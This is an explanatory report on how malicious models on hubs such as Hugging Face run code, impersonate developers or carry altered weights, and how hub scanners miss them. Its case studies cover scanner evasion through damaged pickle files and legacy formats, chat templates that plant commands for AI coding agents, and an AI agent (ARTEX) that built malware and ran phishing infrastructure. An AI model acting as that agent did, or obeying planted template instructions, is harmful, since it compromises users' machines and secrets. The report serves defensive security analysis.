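# Detection of malicious and tampered models on public model hubs

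## How a model upload can do harm and how hubs check uploads

A model hub is a public website where people upload and download AI models. Each upload has its own repository, which consists of a page and a set of files. The files usually include the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves, along with settings, documentation and sometimes program code. Hugging Face is the largest hub; others include ModelScope, OpenCSG and PyTorch Hub. Anyone with an account can publish models there, and a small number of people have published ones that run hidden code, imitate a known developer or carry secretly altered weights. The hub's own scanning programs, a security firm, an academic researcher or a user might notice such uploads.

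Public hubs host too many models for people to inspect them all by hand. Hugging Face had about 2.1 million models in January 2026, with thousands more arriving every day (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026, *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning*). By September it had over 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 18 million users (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*).

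Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, published those numbers when he announced that Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The sale has not closed, so Hugging Face still belongs to its existing shareholders. Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) gave the first half of 2027 as the expected closing date, and EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) repeated that target on 4 December, with regulators still to clear the deal. The US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI, according to Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal* (2026). Huang's announcement lists platform safety among the things Nvidia could improve but gives no detail on scanning uploads.

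### Code in a pickle file

Pickle is a Python file format for saving objects, and has long been the default for weights saved with PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework. A pickle file contains a list of instructions, which Python carries out in order when it loads the file.

Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* page gives a harmless example in which someone saves the sentence "data I want to share with a friend". The resulting file contains five instructions. They declare the version of the format, give the length of what follows, place the sentence on a stack (a pile of working items), store a reference to it for later use, and stop. When the program reaches the stop instruction, it returns the top item on the stack, which is the sentence.

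Other pickle instructions can fetch a function from the Python software on the user's computer and run it with arguments the file supplies. Legitimate models need these instructions to rebuild complicated objects. In Hugging Face's next example, the sender uses them to add a command that prints a taunt. When the friend loads the file, the taunt appears on the screen, and then the data loads intact. With a different function, the file could steal passwords as soon as the user loads it, before they run the model.

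Developers have since built formats that contain no instructions for the loading program to run. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, call these data-based formats, as opposed to code-based ones such as pickle. Safetensors stores only numbers and descriptive data. GGUF, which many people use to run models on their own computers, also restricts a file to a fixed layout of data.

Pickle is still in use. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month, and found pickle files in 929 of them (9.3%). OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM were among the publishers. Users can protect themselves with a restricted loader, which accepts only functions on an approved list, but such loaders also reject some harmless models. PickleBall, for example, failed to load 51 of 252 harmless models in its developers' own evaluation.

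### What safetensors leaves open

Some models have a design that the standard loading software does not support, so their developers must supply Python code along with the weights. To load such a model, a user sets trust_remote_code to true. The loading library then downloads Python files from the repository and runs them with the same rights as any other program on the machine. Siddiq and colleagues illustrate this with DeepSeek-R1. An attacker can copy a harmless model, change its code and publish the result as an improved version. Hijacking a respected developer's account is worse, because users then have a good reason to trust the repository.

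Malicious code in a model repository can run even if the weights are in safetensors or missing. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) recounts a November case, discovered by the security firm JFrog, in which a settings file directed the loading software to the attacker's Python files, which ran before the software read any weights. Leaving trust_remote_code off prevents this only if the software honours the setting. Mascellino's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (July 2026) reports three flaws in diffusers, a Hugging Face library for image-generating models, that let a repository's code run despite the safeguard.

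An attacker can also persuade users to run malware themselves. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository, found by the security firm in May 2026, that imitated an OpenAI release and copied its documentation almost word for word. It included a script that downloaded an infostealer, a program that collects passwords and other stored secrets, onto Windows computers. Users started the script by hand, as they would an installer, so the attack did not depend on the format of the weights. Attackers can also exploit a hub's reputable web address without uploading a model. In December 2026, Fadilpašić's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* (2026) described pages that offered game cheats and directed visitors to malware.

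An attacker can also tamper with the chat template, a less familiar part of a model upload. A language model receives a conversation as one long text, and the chat template is a small script, shipped with the model, that arranges the user's messages and any standing instructions into that text. Someone who edits the template can add an instruction to every conversation without changing the weights, and users rarely see the resulting text. In a GGUF upload, the template is stored inside the model file because, as Pillar Security points out, the format's appeal is that one file contains everything needed to run the model. Repositories that use safetensors normally keep the template in a separate text file, which the weight format does not protect.

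ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) covers five GGUF models found in November by malspark, which had scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face. In two of them, the uploader had attached a Windows remote-access program after the last of the weights, where the software that runs the model never reads. The altered template made the model begin each reply with a command that would unpack and start the program. The templates of the other three contained instructions for AI coding agents to download and run a script. Such a template produces only text, so the harm depends on a person or program acting on it. A cautious person might not, but a coding agent with command-line access may well do so unasked, which makes this route more dangerous than it would have been when people only chatted with models.

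Finally, an attacker can alter the weights themselves. Weight editing changes selected weights after training so that the model gives a chosen answer but otherwise behaves as before. The attack runs no code. It does harm through the model's output, such as a false statement or a line of insecure program code. Safetensors does not prevent this, because a file with altered weights is still valid.

### Hugging Face's checks

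Hugging Face scans every file for malware each time someone commits a change to a repository, according to its *Malware Scanning* page. It has added five checks over the years, and they differ a good deal in what they can find.

ClamAV and PickleScan came first. Hugging Face says on its *Pickle Scanning* page that ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, catches many dangerous files but not pickle exploits. This is probably out of date, because Cisco, which maintains ClamAV, later announced an updated engine that scans every public file on the hub and covers the common pickle file types. PickleScan was meant to catch the pickle exploits that ClamAV originally missed. It reads a pickle's instructions without executing them and lists the functions that the file would import. The hub highlights any that look suspicious, based on lists of safe and dangerous names that Hugging Face maintains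 on a best-effort basis. Hugging Face warns that the scan is not foolproof and leaves the final check to the user. The page gives no starting date for either scan, but both presumably predate October 2024 because it mentions no outside partner.

In that month, the security firm Protect AI joined with its scanner, Guardian. According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on Protect AI, Guardian catches exploits in pickle, Keras and other model formats, and benefits from reports by outside researchers who earn bounties for finding flaws. Guardian had scanned 4.47 million model versions by April 2025, according to Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned*.

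JFrog's scanner followed, with an announcement on 4 March 2025. Code inside a model file is often harmless, so the scanner parses any code it detects and analyses what that code would do, with the aim of raising fewer false alarms, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog. JFrog (2025) called the false positive rate of existing scanners "staggering". JFrog has a product to sell, so that claim needs support from independent laboratory tests.

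The last scanning service Hugging Face added, on 22 October 2025, was VirusTotal, which pools the findings of many antivirus programs. Hugging Face computes a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, and looks it up in VirusTotal's database. If VirusTotal has analysed an identical file before, the hub displays the result. *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security* (xcid and bquintero, 2025) describes this as continuous scanning of more than 2.2 million public repositories, but the contents of the files never leave Hugging Face. This protects privacy, but it also means the lookup can detect only known malware that someone has uploaded again, not a newly built malicious file.

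As Hugging Face describes them, none of the five checks involves prompting a model and examining its answers, so they would not flag a safetensors file whose weights had been edited.

### Labels, and what happens after a label

A visitor to a repository sees the scan results beside each file. The labels vary with the scanner and the year. The general documentation lists "ok" or "infected", pickle scans use "safe", "caution" or "unsafe", and a 2026 incident report shows "No issue" or "queued". VirusTotal (2025) adds a link from the label to its full public report. If a file has no badge, it may be waiting to be scanned, or the scan may be in progress or may have failed, according to Hugging Face.

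Qin and colleagues collected these labels for the popular repositories in their survey. Of 8,859 files with a valid pickle scan, 5,840 were "safe", 2,998 (about a third) were "caution" and 21 were "unsafe". The "caution" files included one from Nvidia with 1.5 million downloads a month. It is hard to see how users should act on such a common warning. Another 685 pickle files had no valid scan result, and the most popular of those, from IBM, had 2.6 million monthly downloads. Some "unsafe" files are researchers' demonstrations rather than attacks. Hugging Face links to a repository of test files to show what a scan report looks like.

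An "unsafe" label apparently does not stop anyone from downloading the file. If a scan finds at least one unsafe file, Hugging Face displays a warning on the repository and advises the owner to remove the file. Its documentation on scanning does not mention blocking. *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, an article from about early 2024, reports that flagged models usually stayed up and that users downloaded them at their own risk. Hugging Face staff do take repositories down, often within hours of a report, but they make that decision separately from the label.

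Many people who download models also miss the warning because they never browse the hub. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes the warning as a little tag that users see while browsing, and concludes that people who download models have little or no protection. Developers usually load a model with a line of code that names the repository, and the library fetches the files. A developer who copies that line from a tutorial may never open the page with the tag.

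### "Given enough eyeballs"

If the scanners miss a harmful upload, one of the 18 million users may still notice it. The idea that a large public will catch what a few specialists overlook comes from open-source software. Its best-known statement is in the programmer Eric Raymond's 1997 essay about Linux, an operating system built by volunteers, *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." He argued that with enough testers and fellow developers, somebody will soon pin down almost any problem, and the fix will be obvious to somebody, who may well be a different person.

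Raymond's claim that many eyes find bugs is harder to apply to a model hub than to Linux. The bugs he had in mind were accidents, and people tended to notice them because something failed. A malicious uploader tries to make everything appear to work. The best way to judge whether many eyes help on a hub is to examine the evidence for each part of the claim.

To find harmful content in a model upload, people have to inspect its files, not just download them, and some files are easier to inspect than others. Python code in a repository is plain text that anyone can read in a browser. Inspecting a pickle requires a special tool, and reading a chat template inside a GGUF file requires at least a viewer. A person would learn nothing from reading through a model's billions of weights.

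People who check uploads must be able to recognise real faults without flagging harmless files. In a Hugging Face thread titled *Illegal or restricted content*, a user reported a 44-byte file as suspicious. The file's owner replied that it was a documented demonstration of a software bug, and the user withdrew the complaint as a mistake.

People who recognise a malicious upload also have to report it before it does harm. This requirement is stricter than any in Raymond's argument for open-source development. A Linux bug that took a month to surface was still a success for the open method once someone had fixed it. But code that steals passwords when a model is loaded can harm its first victim within seconds.

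The probabilities of the three steps multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one downloader in 100 opens the files, one in ten of those recognises the trick, and half of these report it. Then one downloader in 2,000 reports the upload. Users would most likely not report a repository with 100 downloads. One with 200,000 downloads would draw about 100 reports, but the first would come, on average, only after about 2,000 people had downloaded it. User scrutiny, if it works at all, should therefore work best on popular uploads, and it should rarely catch a problem early.

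### Reading a case report

Determining who catches malicious uploads requires the same few facts about each case. The most important is the finder, the person, firm or program that first identified the upload as malicious. HiddenLayer was the finder of the fake OpenAI repository, for example, even though Hugging Face's team removed it. In practice, the finder is the first to make the discovery known, because a user who grew suspicious, deleted the file and told nobody leaves no record.

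The next fact to record is how the malicious model was discovered. A firm that scans a whole hub may find it before it harms anyone, while a person who examines an infected computer finds it only afterward. Time online runs from upload to removal, or to discovery if there is no removal date. The remaining facts are the download count and the scanner's label, ideally the label at the time of discovery, because it can change once the scanner's makers learn of the case.

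On 30 March 2026, halaali198 reported finding reverse shell malware on Hugging Face in a 10.2-kilobyte pickle file presented as a Qwen2 language model (*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*, 2026). The repository had been online for three days and had 108 downloads. Every scanner on the hub either returned "No issue" or still had the file in its queue. Real language models take up at least hundreds of megabytes, so the size alone might have warned anyone who looked at the file list.

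Download counts need the most care, because headlines report them as numbers of victims. The false OpenAI repository showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours, but The Hacker News (2026) reported a suspicion that the attackers had inflated both figures to make the repository look trustworthy. A genuine download causes an infection only if the user loads the file or runs the script on a system the malware targets, and the script in this repository delivered its malware only on Windows. Some downloads will also come from researchers and automated scanners.

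The malspark case shows how much a download count can differ from the number of victims. malspark reported more than 2,400 victims, based on 2,428 downloads across five models. But 1,946 of these downloads were of the two models with the hidden Windows program, and their uploader added the trigger to the template only on 26 November, a day before malspark took the count. As ThreatRoundup notes, anyone who downloaded them earlier had the malware on disk but nothing to start it. The count can also be too low, since one of the other models had a copy on Ollama, another site for distributing models, and a Hugging Face counter does not include downloads from there.

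Direct evidence of victims is rare because it is usually stored on the attacker's own server. In the November case with the attacker's Python files, however, ThreatRoundup writes that the malware sent stolen data back to Hugging Face, where JFrog could examine it, and that the only machine that had sent any was the one used to build the malware.

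## Case reports of models that run code when loaded

Most of the detailed reports on models that run malicious code when loaded come from security firms. An early one, JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*, appeared in the first months of 2024, about a year before Hugging Face adopted the firm's scanner.

### About 100 flagged models in 2024

By then JFrog had built a system that scanned every new model on the hub several times a day. It concentrated on files made with PyTorch and Keras, another machine-learning framework, because both were popular and researchers had published ways of hiding code in them. In a Keras file, the code is stored in a special layer of the model. Hugging Face's transformers library, which many people use to load models, accepts only the weights from such files, so it does not run the code, but opening the same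 file with Keras itself does.

The scans found about 100 models with harmful payloads. According to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, about 95% of them were PyTorch models and the rest were Keras models. PyTorch was already the most common type on the hub, so these shares don't mean that a PyTorch file is more likely than a Keras file to be malicious. The article also reports that about half of the models could hijack objects on the user's system, a category too broad to show what the uploaders wanted. About 20% opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's computer to the attacker's that lets the attacker run commands on the victim's computer.

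JFrog closely examined one of the reverse-shell models, a PyTorch file uploaded by a new user named baller423. JFrog's system flagged the file. When someone loaded it, hidden code checked the computer's operating system and then connected to a fixed internet address. The repository was no longer available when JFrog published. JFrog does not give the model's upload date, download count or Hugging Face label, so it is unclear whether the hub's own scanner missed it.

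The address belonged to KREONET, a South Korean network for research institutions, which suggests that the uploader may have been a researcher. Copies with other addresses soon appeared. One, uploaded by an account named star23, connected to a machine in a data centre. Its page told visitors not to download it, which an attacker would have little reason to do.

Several users reported another of star23's models as dangerous, and Hugging Face then blocked it. JFrog takes the reports as a sign that these users were victims. They may have been, but they could also have reported the model after reading its code or seeing a warning label, without loading it.

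JFrog set up a honeypot, a decoy computer with fake passwords and a data scientist's usual programs, to learn what the uploader wanted. The decoy stayed connected to the uploader's server for about a day but received no commands. The uploader may have been a researcher who only wanted to prove that the connection worked, or a criminal who recognised the decoy.

It is unclear how many of the 100 models were proof-of-concept uploads, which researchers post to show that an attack works. JFrog writes that it counted only models with "real, harmful payloads" and excluded false positives. Later in the same report, it writes that most "malicious" payloads are attempts by researchers and bounty hunters to run code for seemingly legitimate purposes. One of its examples only opens the calculator on a Mac. If most of the 100 models were such attempts, fewer than 50 were attacks. If JFrog removed the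 demonstrations before counting, the number could be close to 100. JFrog gives no figure that would settle this, and even its main example may have been a researcher's work.

### Damaged pickle files in 2025

In February 2025 the security firm ReversingLabs described two more PyTorch models that opened reverse shells and named the technique nullifAI. The firm's commercial scanner, Spectra Assure, had flagged the files under three rules, for pickle data that can run code, start new processes and use the network. ReversingLabs acknowledges that a harmless model can do these things too, so its researchers analyzed the files to see what the code did.

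Hugging Face's scans had not marked either model as unsafe. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* reports that, judging from screenshots, the models had gone unnoticed for more than eight months, and it shows a clean result from the hub for one of them. The hub's checks also included Protect AI's Guardian for roughly the last three of those months.

ReversingLabs traced one weakness to a difference in how PickleScan and Python read a damaged file. Python runs a pickle's instructions in order, without checking them all first, until it reaches the end or an instruction it cannot follow. PickleScan first checked that the file was valid, and searched for dangerous functions only if it was. In both models, the malicious code was at the beginning and the damage came after it. Python would therefore run the code before stopping with an error, while PickleScan would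 report the error and miss the code.

ReversingLabs confirmed this with its own pickle, which created a small text file when loaded. PickleScan warned about the intact version, as expected. The researchers then damaged the pickle by inserting a single byte near the end. PickleScan now reported an error but no dangerous function, although loading the damaged pickle still created the text file before failing.

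Damage to a pickle was enough to get past PickleScan, but these two models may have gone undetected for a different reason. PyTorch normally packs a model as a ZIP archive, but the uploader had used a different compression format, which ReversingLabs thinks is probably why PickleScan did not flag them. The format also prevented PyTorch's default loading function from opening the files. Anyone who tried to load the models in the ordinary way would have received an error message and not been infected, which would be strange if the models were meant to attack strangers. ReversingLabs thought they looked more like a test of a new method, partly because they did not imitate any popular model. It does not give a download count.

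The firm reported the models on 20 January 2025. Hugging Face removed them in less than 24 hours and changed PickleScan to identify threats in damaged files. The change mattered more than the removal because it also applied to later uploads. PickleScan still relied on a denylist, a list of functions to flag. Researchers at Checkmarx, another security firm, had already found functions that could run code but were not on the list.

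A related problem appeared in March 2026 in the false Qwen2 model that halaali198 reported. The uploader had packed a pickle in an old PyTorch archive format that PyTorch still opens. According to halaali198, the common scanners are designed for the modern format and either fail to read the old one or skip it, so they missed a command in plain text inside the file. Academic researchers had already described this weakness, but halaali198 knew of no earlier case of someone exploiting it on a real hub. Hugging Face removed the repository after the report.

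In both cases the scanner failed before it could check any function, so a longer denylist would not have helped. The scanner has to open every file that the loading software can open, including old formats and broken files, and it should treat a file it cannot read as suspicious rather than label it "No issue".

### Thirty-one false Qwen2 models in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, another security firm, Pluto Security, uncovered a larger campaign of 31 malicious repositories under seven Hugging Face accounts, according to *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian news site SecurityLab. The campaign had begun in September, and the attacker presented the uploads as small test versions of Qwen2, a family of language models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

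The attacker targeted people who use programs such as Xinference and GPUStack to run models on servers with graphics processors. These servers are valuable for mining cryptocurrency. If a user had turned on trust_remote_code, Python files from the repository ran before any model loaded, so the attack did not need to exploit a software flaw.

The most popular of the 31 repositories contained no model. Its script installed a mining program, disguised it as a Linux system process and restarted it whenever it stopped. The script also deleted mining programs that rival attackers had left on the machine. Some versions also opened a reverse shell, so deleting the miner would not necessarily have locked the attacker out.

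That repository had 28,412 downloads by 28 October. The whole campaign had a little over 32,000, so the other 30 repositories averaged about 120 each. Pluto warns that the download count is not a count of infected servers.

Pluto discovered the first wave because the attacker had accidentally left backup files in a test account, which led the researchers to the other uploads. Hugging Face and the Chinese hub ModelScope removed the accounts after complaints, presumably from Pluto. A few days later, 19 more repositories appeared. The attacker then published a version that could break out of a container, the isolated environment in which many servers run programs, and take over the server.

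Removing the accounts was evidently only a minor setback for the attacker, who could easily open new ones and upload the same files again. When Antipov's article appeared on 31 October, Hugging Face had blocked the main repository, but a copy was still available under another account. If the copied files were identical, a simple comparison of their hashes with those of the blocked repository would have found them, but Antipov does not specify how closely the copy matched.

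Hugging Face's automated checks did not detect the threat in the main repository. Antipov explains that the Protect AI and JFrog scanners checked for known malware and dangerous file formats. The attacker used ordinary Python scripts, which a scanner could have recognised as dangerous only by working out what they did when they ran. JFrog had advertised its ability to analyse code inside model files, but this evidently did not help it detect malicious code in a separate Python file.

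A stricter scanner could flag any script that downloads a program and keeps it running in the background, but this would cause false alarms because some legitimate installation scripts do the same. A narrower rule might work better, such as flagging for review any repository that claims to hold a language model but contains only a script, whatever the script does. halaali198 made a similar suggestion about the tiny file in the March case.

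This case has better evidence of victims than the earlier ones. Pluto estimated that the attacker's main cryptocurrency wallet had received about $5,000 worth of Pearl. The researchers also saw nine machines, probably all from one computing cluster, start mining at the same time. The machines stopped about six minutes later, possibly because an administrator intervened. If so, the administrator caught the malware but may not have reported it to Hugging Face or Pluto.

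Pluto attributes the campaign to a Chinese-speaking attacker who wanted money. The code contained comments in simplified Chinese, the attacker's servers were in Alibaba's cloud, and the hours of activity were consistent with this attribution. None of this identifies a person, and someone could have faked the comments. The earnings are stronger evidence about motive. A researcher demonstrating a weakness would not need to mine cryptocurrency on other people's servers or return after the hub removed the accounts.

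### An AI agent's uploads in November 2026

On 24 November 2026, a new account published a model named llama-3.2-1b-tuned, presented as a version of Meta's Llama. It was the first upload in the case mentioned earlier, in which the malware stole data from the machine that had built it. According to ThreatRoundup, the theft occurred fourteen seconds after the upload.

The stolen data included an OpenAI access key, a database password and a list of tasks. JFrog concluded from these, with high confidence, that the uploader was ARTEX, an AI agent designed to attack computer systems, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The agent was also operating a phishing server, used to trick people into revealing passwords, and a set of relays that route internet traffic through home connections to hide its origin. JFrog has not identified the person who directed the agent.

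The agent had put the same malicious code in several places. Besides the Python files, the first model had two malicious pickle files and a chat template written to run commands. PyTorch has blocked such pickles by default since version 2.6, and up-to-date versions of the transformers library restrict templates enough to block the commands. Some servers process chat templates without this restriction, so they would have remained exposed. The Python files still worked if the user had turned on trust_remote_code.

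After the first upload, the account published nine malformed repositories, apparently to probe how loading software handles a model's tokenizer, which divides text into the units the model reads. Then, five hours after the first model, it released another, mistral-7b-utterance, under a new account name. This model had no weights, so a scan for malicious pickles could not find anything. Hugging Face displayed no warning on it. The code searched for folders and settings that appeared to belong to one particular system for running models, which suggests that the operator had a specific target.

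Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, a far quicker response than for the two nullifAI models, which were online for more than eight months. JFrog's practice of scanning new uploads may explain the speed, but ThreatRoundup does not report how the firm found the first model. The leaked secrets that revealed so much about the uploader did not necessarily lead JFrog to it. ThreatRoundup also gives no download count.

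An agent can change its method much faster than most people could. This one made 11 uploads of models and malformed repositories in about five hours, and the last model avoided the hub's warnings. Writing new code for each version would also get past the VirusTotal lookup. The agent made a basic mistake that its operator could avoid next time by running the first test on a machine with no secrets.

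### Telling attacks from demonstrations

To decide whether an upload was an attack, JFrog looked at the payload and ReversingLabs gave weight to disguise. Researchers usually choose a harmless payload, such as one that opens a web page or signals a server they control. JFrog considers a reverse shell to a real address unacceptable because it sees not publishing working malicious code as a basic rule of security research. ReversingLabs reasoned that an attacker wants people to load the model and will normally give it an attractive or familiar name, which the uploader of the nullifAI models had not done.

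These signs conflict for the uploads that the two firms reported. The nullifAI models opened reverse shells, so by JFrog's standard they were more than a demonstration. baller423's model was named goober2, which would not attract anyone looking for a well-known model, so by ReversingLabs' standard it resembles a test. Help Net Security notes that one nullifAI model, ballr7, has a name similar to those JFrog had found a year earlier. The same person may have made them all, or a later uploader may have copied an earlier one, but neither would show whether the purpose was criminal.

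Disguise does not reliably indicate malicious intent either, because researchers also imitate trusted publishers. *Practicalities of Malicious Models* (2024) is a security practitioner's first-hand account of registering organisations on Hugging Face under names that belong to others, to test whether people would trust them. The practitioner and colleagues often grew careless and ran several of these accounts from the same browser session or with related email addresses. According to the practitioner, real attackers make the same mistake.

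The article proposes that Hugging Face look for such links between accounts. This could help the hub find all the uploads from one source, though it would not distinguish researchers from criminals. It might have helped against Pluto's attacker, who used seven accounts, although a careful person can avoid creating such links.

It is also unclear whether the November agent was carrying out a real attack or a security test commissioned by a company. Some of its files had "evil" in their names, and it had set up an organisation whose name began with "probe". A thief trying to go unnoticed would avoid such names. But the malware collected working passwords, and the agent was running a phishing server at the same time. The search for one particular platform is consistent with either a commissioned test or a criminal targeting one victim. JFrog believed the aim was to steal passwords and keys.

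A model with a working reverse shell endangers any user who loads it, whatever the uploader intended. An outsider might take over the server it connects to, or the researcher who uploaded it might be less honest than they seem. Hugging Face therefore has good reason to remove such a model without first establishing a motive. For a harmless demonstration that opens a calculator, a clear notice may be enough.

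The uploader's motive matters much more for research on who catches malicious uploads, because demonstrations can distort the record. Researchers often post a model because it gets past a scanner. JFrog's team did so in 2024, with an upload that ran code while its page showed no warning. Including such models makes scanners look worse than they would against ordinary criminals, some of whom reuse old tricks. But researchers also post simple examples that any scanner should flag, which make detection look easier than it is. Bounties for finding flaws encourage both kinds of upload. A fair count would separate demonstrations from malicious uploads and put doubtful cases in a third group.

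### Why case reports cannot give a miss rate

A case report can prove that a scanner missed a particular upload if it includes the file, evidence that the payload works, and a record of the scanner's label from before anyone alerted its makers. The nullifAI report largely meets this standard, and its controlled test with a damaged pickle identified a fault that Hugging Face could repair. Pluto's findings show that the hub's checks also failed against ordinary Python scripts. The 2024 report on baller423 is weaker evidence against the hub's scanner because it does not record the label on that model.

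The reports cannot show a scanner's false negative rate, the share of malicious files it misses. Ten published misses by one scanner would mean a rate of 10% if it had correctly flagged 90 other malicious uploads, but 0.1% if it had flagged 9,990. Firms rarely write an article about each file that a hub's scanner caught, so the published cases do not show how many it flagged.

Some misses may also remain undiscovered. In the example with 90 correct detections, another 90 such misses would make the true miss rate about 53% instead of 10%. Laboratory tests can measure error rates on files whose contents the researchers know, although the researchers have to choose which files to include. A search of a whole hub, such as the malspark scan that Düzgün described in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (2026), can count the uploads that match a chosen set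 of warning signs, but it misses malware that lacks those signs.

Security firms have more reason than ordinary users to write about the suspicious files they find, so the number of reports from these firms is a poor measure of their share of all discoveries. JFrog and ReversingLabs sell scanning products, and both ended their reports by recommending them. A model that the firm's product caught and the hub's scanner passed makes good advertising. This does not make the technical findings wrong, and others could check the nullifAI result by repeating the test.

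Researchers are also more likely to notice prominent uploads. HiddenLayer, for example, identified the fake OpenAI repository when it was already among the hub's top trending models. A malicious model with 20 downloads might stay online for years without anyone examining it, especially if it were aimed at a single company.

Finally, the published cases probably overrepresent careless attackers. Pluto found the first wave of false Qwen2 models through backup files that the attacker had forgotten, and JFrog could describe the November agent in detail because the agent had stolen its own passwords. The same methods might have revealed much less about an attacker who kept test accounts private and test machines empty.

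## Case reports of repositories that impersonate known developers

Users already trust known developers, so an uploader who impersonates one does not need to exploit a weakness in a scanner or file format. The fake Qwen2 repositories in Antipov's article relied partly on this trust. The best-documented impersonation on a model hub is Open-OSS/privacy-filter, the fake OpenAI repository from May 2026.

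### The false Privacy Filter

OpenAI released the real Privacy Filter in April 2026. The model finds personal information in text so that people can remove it, according to The Hacker News. The imitator copied the model card, which is the documentation visitors see first on a repository's page, and kept its link to OpenAI's PDF about the model.

An impersonator can copy a model card in seconds, and a user who relies on documentation cannot tell the copy from the original. In a survey reported in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), 37.5% of people who reuse other developers' models rated documentation quality as critical to their choice. Model size was the only factor that more of them rated as critical (40.3%).

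The false card differed from OpenAI's in one place. HiddenLayer found that its instructions were to download the whole repository and run a script, start.bat on Windows or loader.py on Linux and macOS. The page for OpenAI's *privacy-filter* explains how to use the model with standard libraries. Users could have noticed the difference by comparing the two pages, but those who believe they are already on OpenAI's page have little reason to look for another.

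The loader.py script began with decoy code that included a dummy model and printed fake training output. It then called a function that was named like a file integrity check but fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. The attacker could change that command at any time without editing the repository, which never contained the infostealer itself. HiddenLayer does not report how Hugging Face's scanners had labelled the script.

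On Linux and macOS the command failed without an error message. On Windows it started a chain of downloads that requested administrator rights, excluded the malware from Microsoft's antivirus scans, and then ran the infostealer. The infostealer took screenshots and collected browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and data from the chat service Discord. It also took session cookies, which keep a user logged in to a website and can let a thief into an account without the password or a second login step. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run the files on Windows to wipe the computer.

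HiddenLayer identified the malicious code on the afternoon of 7 May and reported it to Hugging Face. The firm published a warning the same day, while the repository was still trending. Hugging Face had removed the repository by the time HiddenLayer updated the warning early the next morning. HiddenLayer does not explain what first drew its attention to the repository, so an automated scan or someone looking at the trending page may have found it.

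A user may have found the malware independently. According to tokenfeed, a site that appears to publish machine-written news, a member of the Reddit forum r/LocalLLaMA identified it and reported it to Hugging Face and Microsoft. AI-Radar's *Malware Alert* describes similar reports but does not name the user. Neither gives a time, so the user could have found it before or after HiddenLayer did. AI-Radar also writes that the malware made itself persistent on the computer, whereas HiddenLayer found that it deleted its scheduled task within seconds. Both summaries are weak evidence, and HiddenLayer remains the finder according to the dated sources. If the forum member was first, this would be a rare case of a user catching a prominent malicious upload before a security firm did.

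### Faked likes and downloads

The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending page and received about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considered the numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated" and examined the names of the accounts that had liked the repository.

Of the 667 accounts, 504 had names made of a first name, a hyphen, a last name and three digits. Another 153 combined an adjective, a noun and four digits. Only ten fitted neither pattern, so 98.5% of the likes came from accounts whose names a simple program could have generated. So many unconnected people are unlikely to have chosen names from two templates by chance, although real people sometimes choose such names and HiddenLayer does not report how common they are among accounts that like a genuine popular model. Some of the accounts also followed another account that was distributing nearly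 the same malware.

HiddenLayer has no similar breakdown for the downloads, and Hugging Face's download totals can be far higher than the number of people behind them. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the hub counts requests for certain files in a repository, usually a small settings file, even if the user's program asks only for details about the file and does not fetch it. Hugging Face also does not adjust the totals for repeated downloads by the same user, according to its *Publisher Analytics*.

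Hugging Face may correct download totals later. In 2026 a user on its forum noticed that the all-time counts for several public models had fallen from one day to the next. A reply in *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* suggested that filtering or a correction might explain the drop, but an outsider could not confirm either. A correction days later would not help someone who had already chosen a model because it was trending.

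Hugging Face can also export logs with scrambled user and network identifiers to publishers who pay for them. The company could presumably use the same data to estimate how many people downloaded the fake Privacy Filter, but HiddenLayer's report contains no such estimate. TechRadar's *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face* nevertheless reported that the malware had reached more than 240,000 computers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* gave the same figure as a number of downloads and included HiddenLayer's warning about inflated download counts.

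People often treat a model's popularity as a sign that others have checked it, which is reasonable if the downloads are real. At the invented rate used earlier, one report for every 2,000 downloaders, 244,000 real downloads of a malicious model would produce about 122 reports, so a visitor who found no complaints could be confident that the model was harmless. But if only 200 of the downloads were real, there would be a 90% chance that nobody had reported the model yet. The visitor would see the same download count and no complaints, and would wrongly conclude that the model was harmless.

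Attackers also fake popularity on other sites. The game-cheat campaign that Fadilpašić described involved 3,501 Spaces (apps hosted on Hugging Face) and 1,559 repositories on GitHub, a code-sharing site. According to CyberSec24's *Fake Game Cheats on GitHub and Hugging Face Spread Malware* (2026), JFrog found that some of the GitHub accounts had exchanged about 340,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes, which made new repositories look established.

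Faking popularity is risky for the attacker because it can attract security researchers as well as victims. Other uploads with nearly the same malware as the fake Privacy Filter had been online much longer.

### Six related repositories

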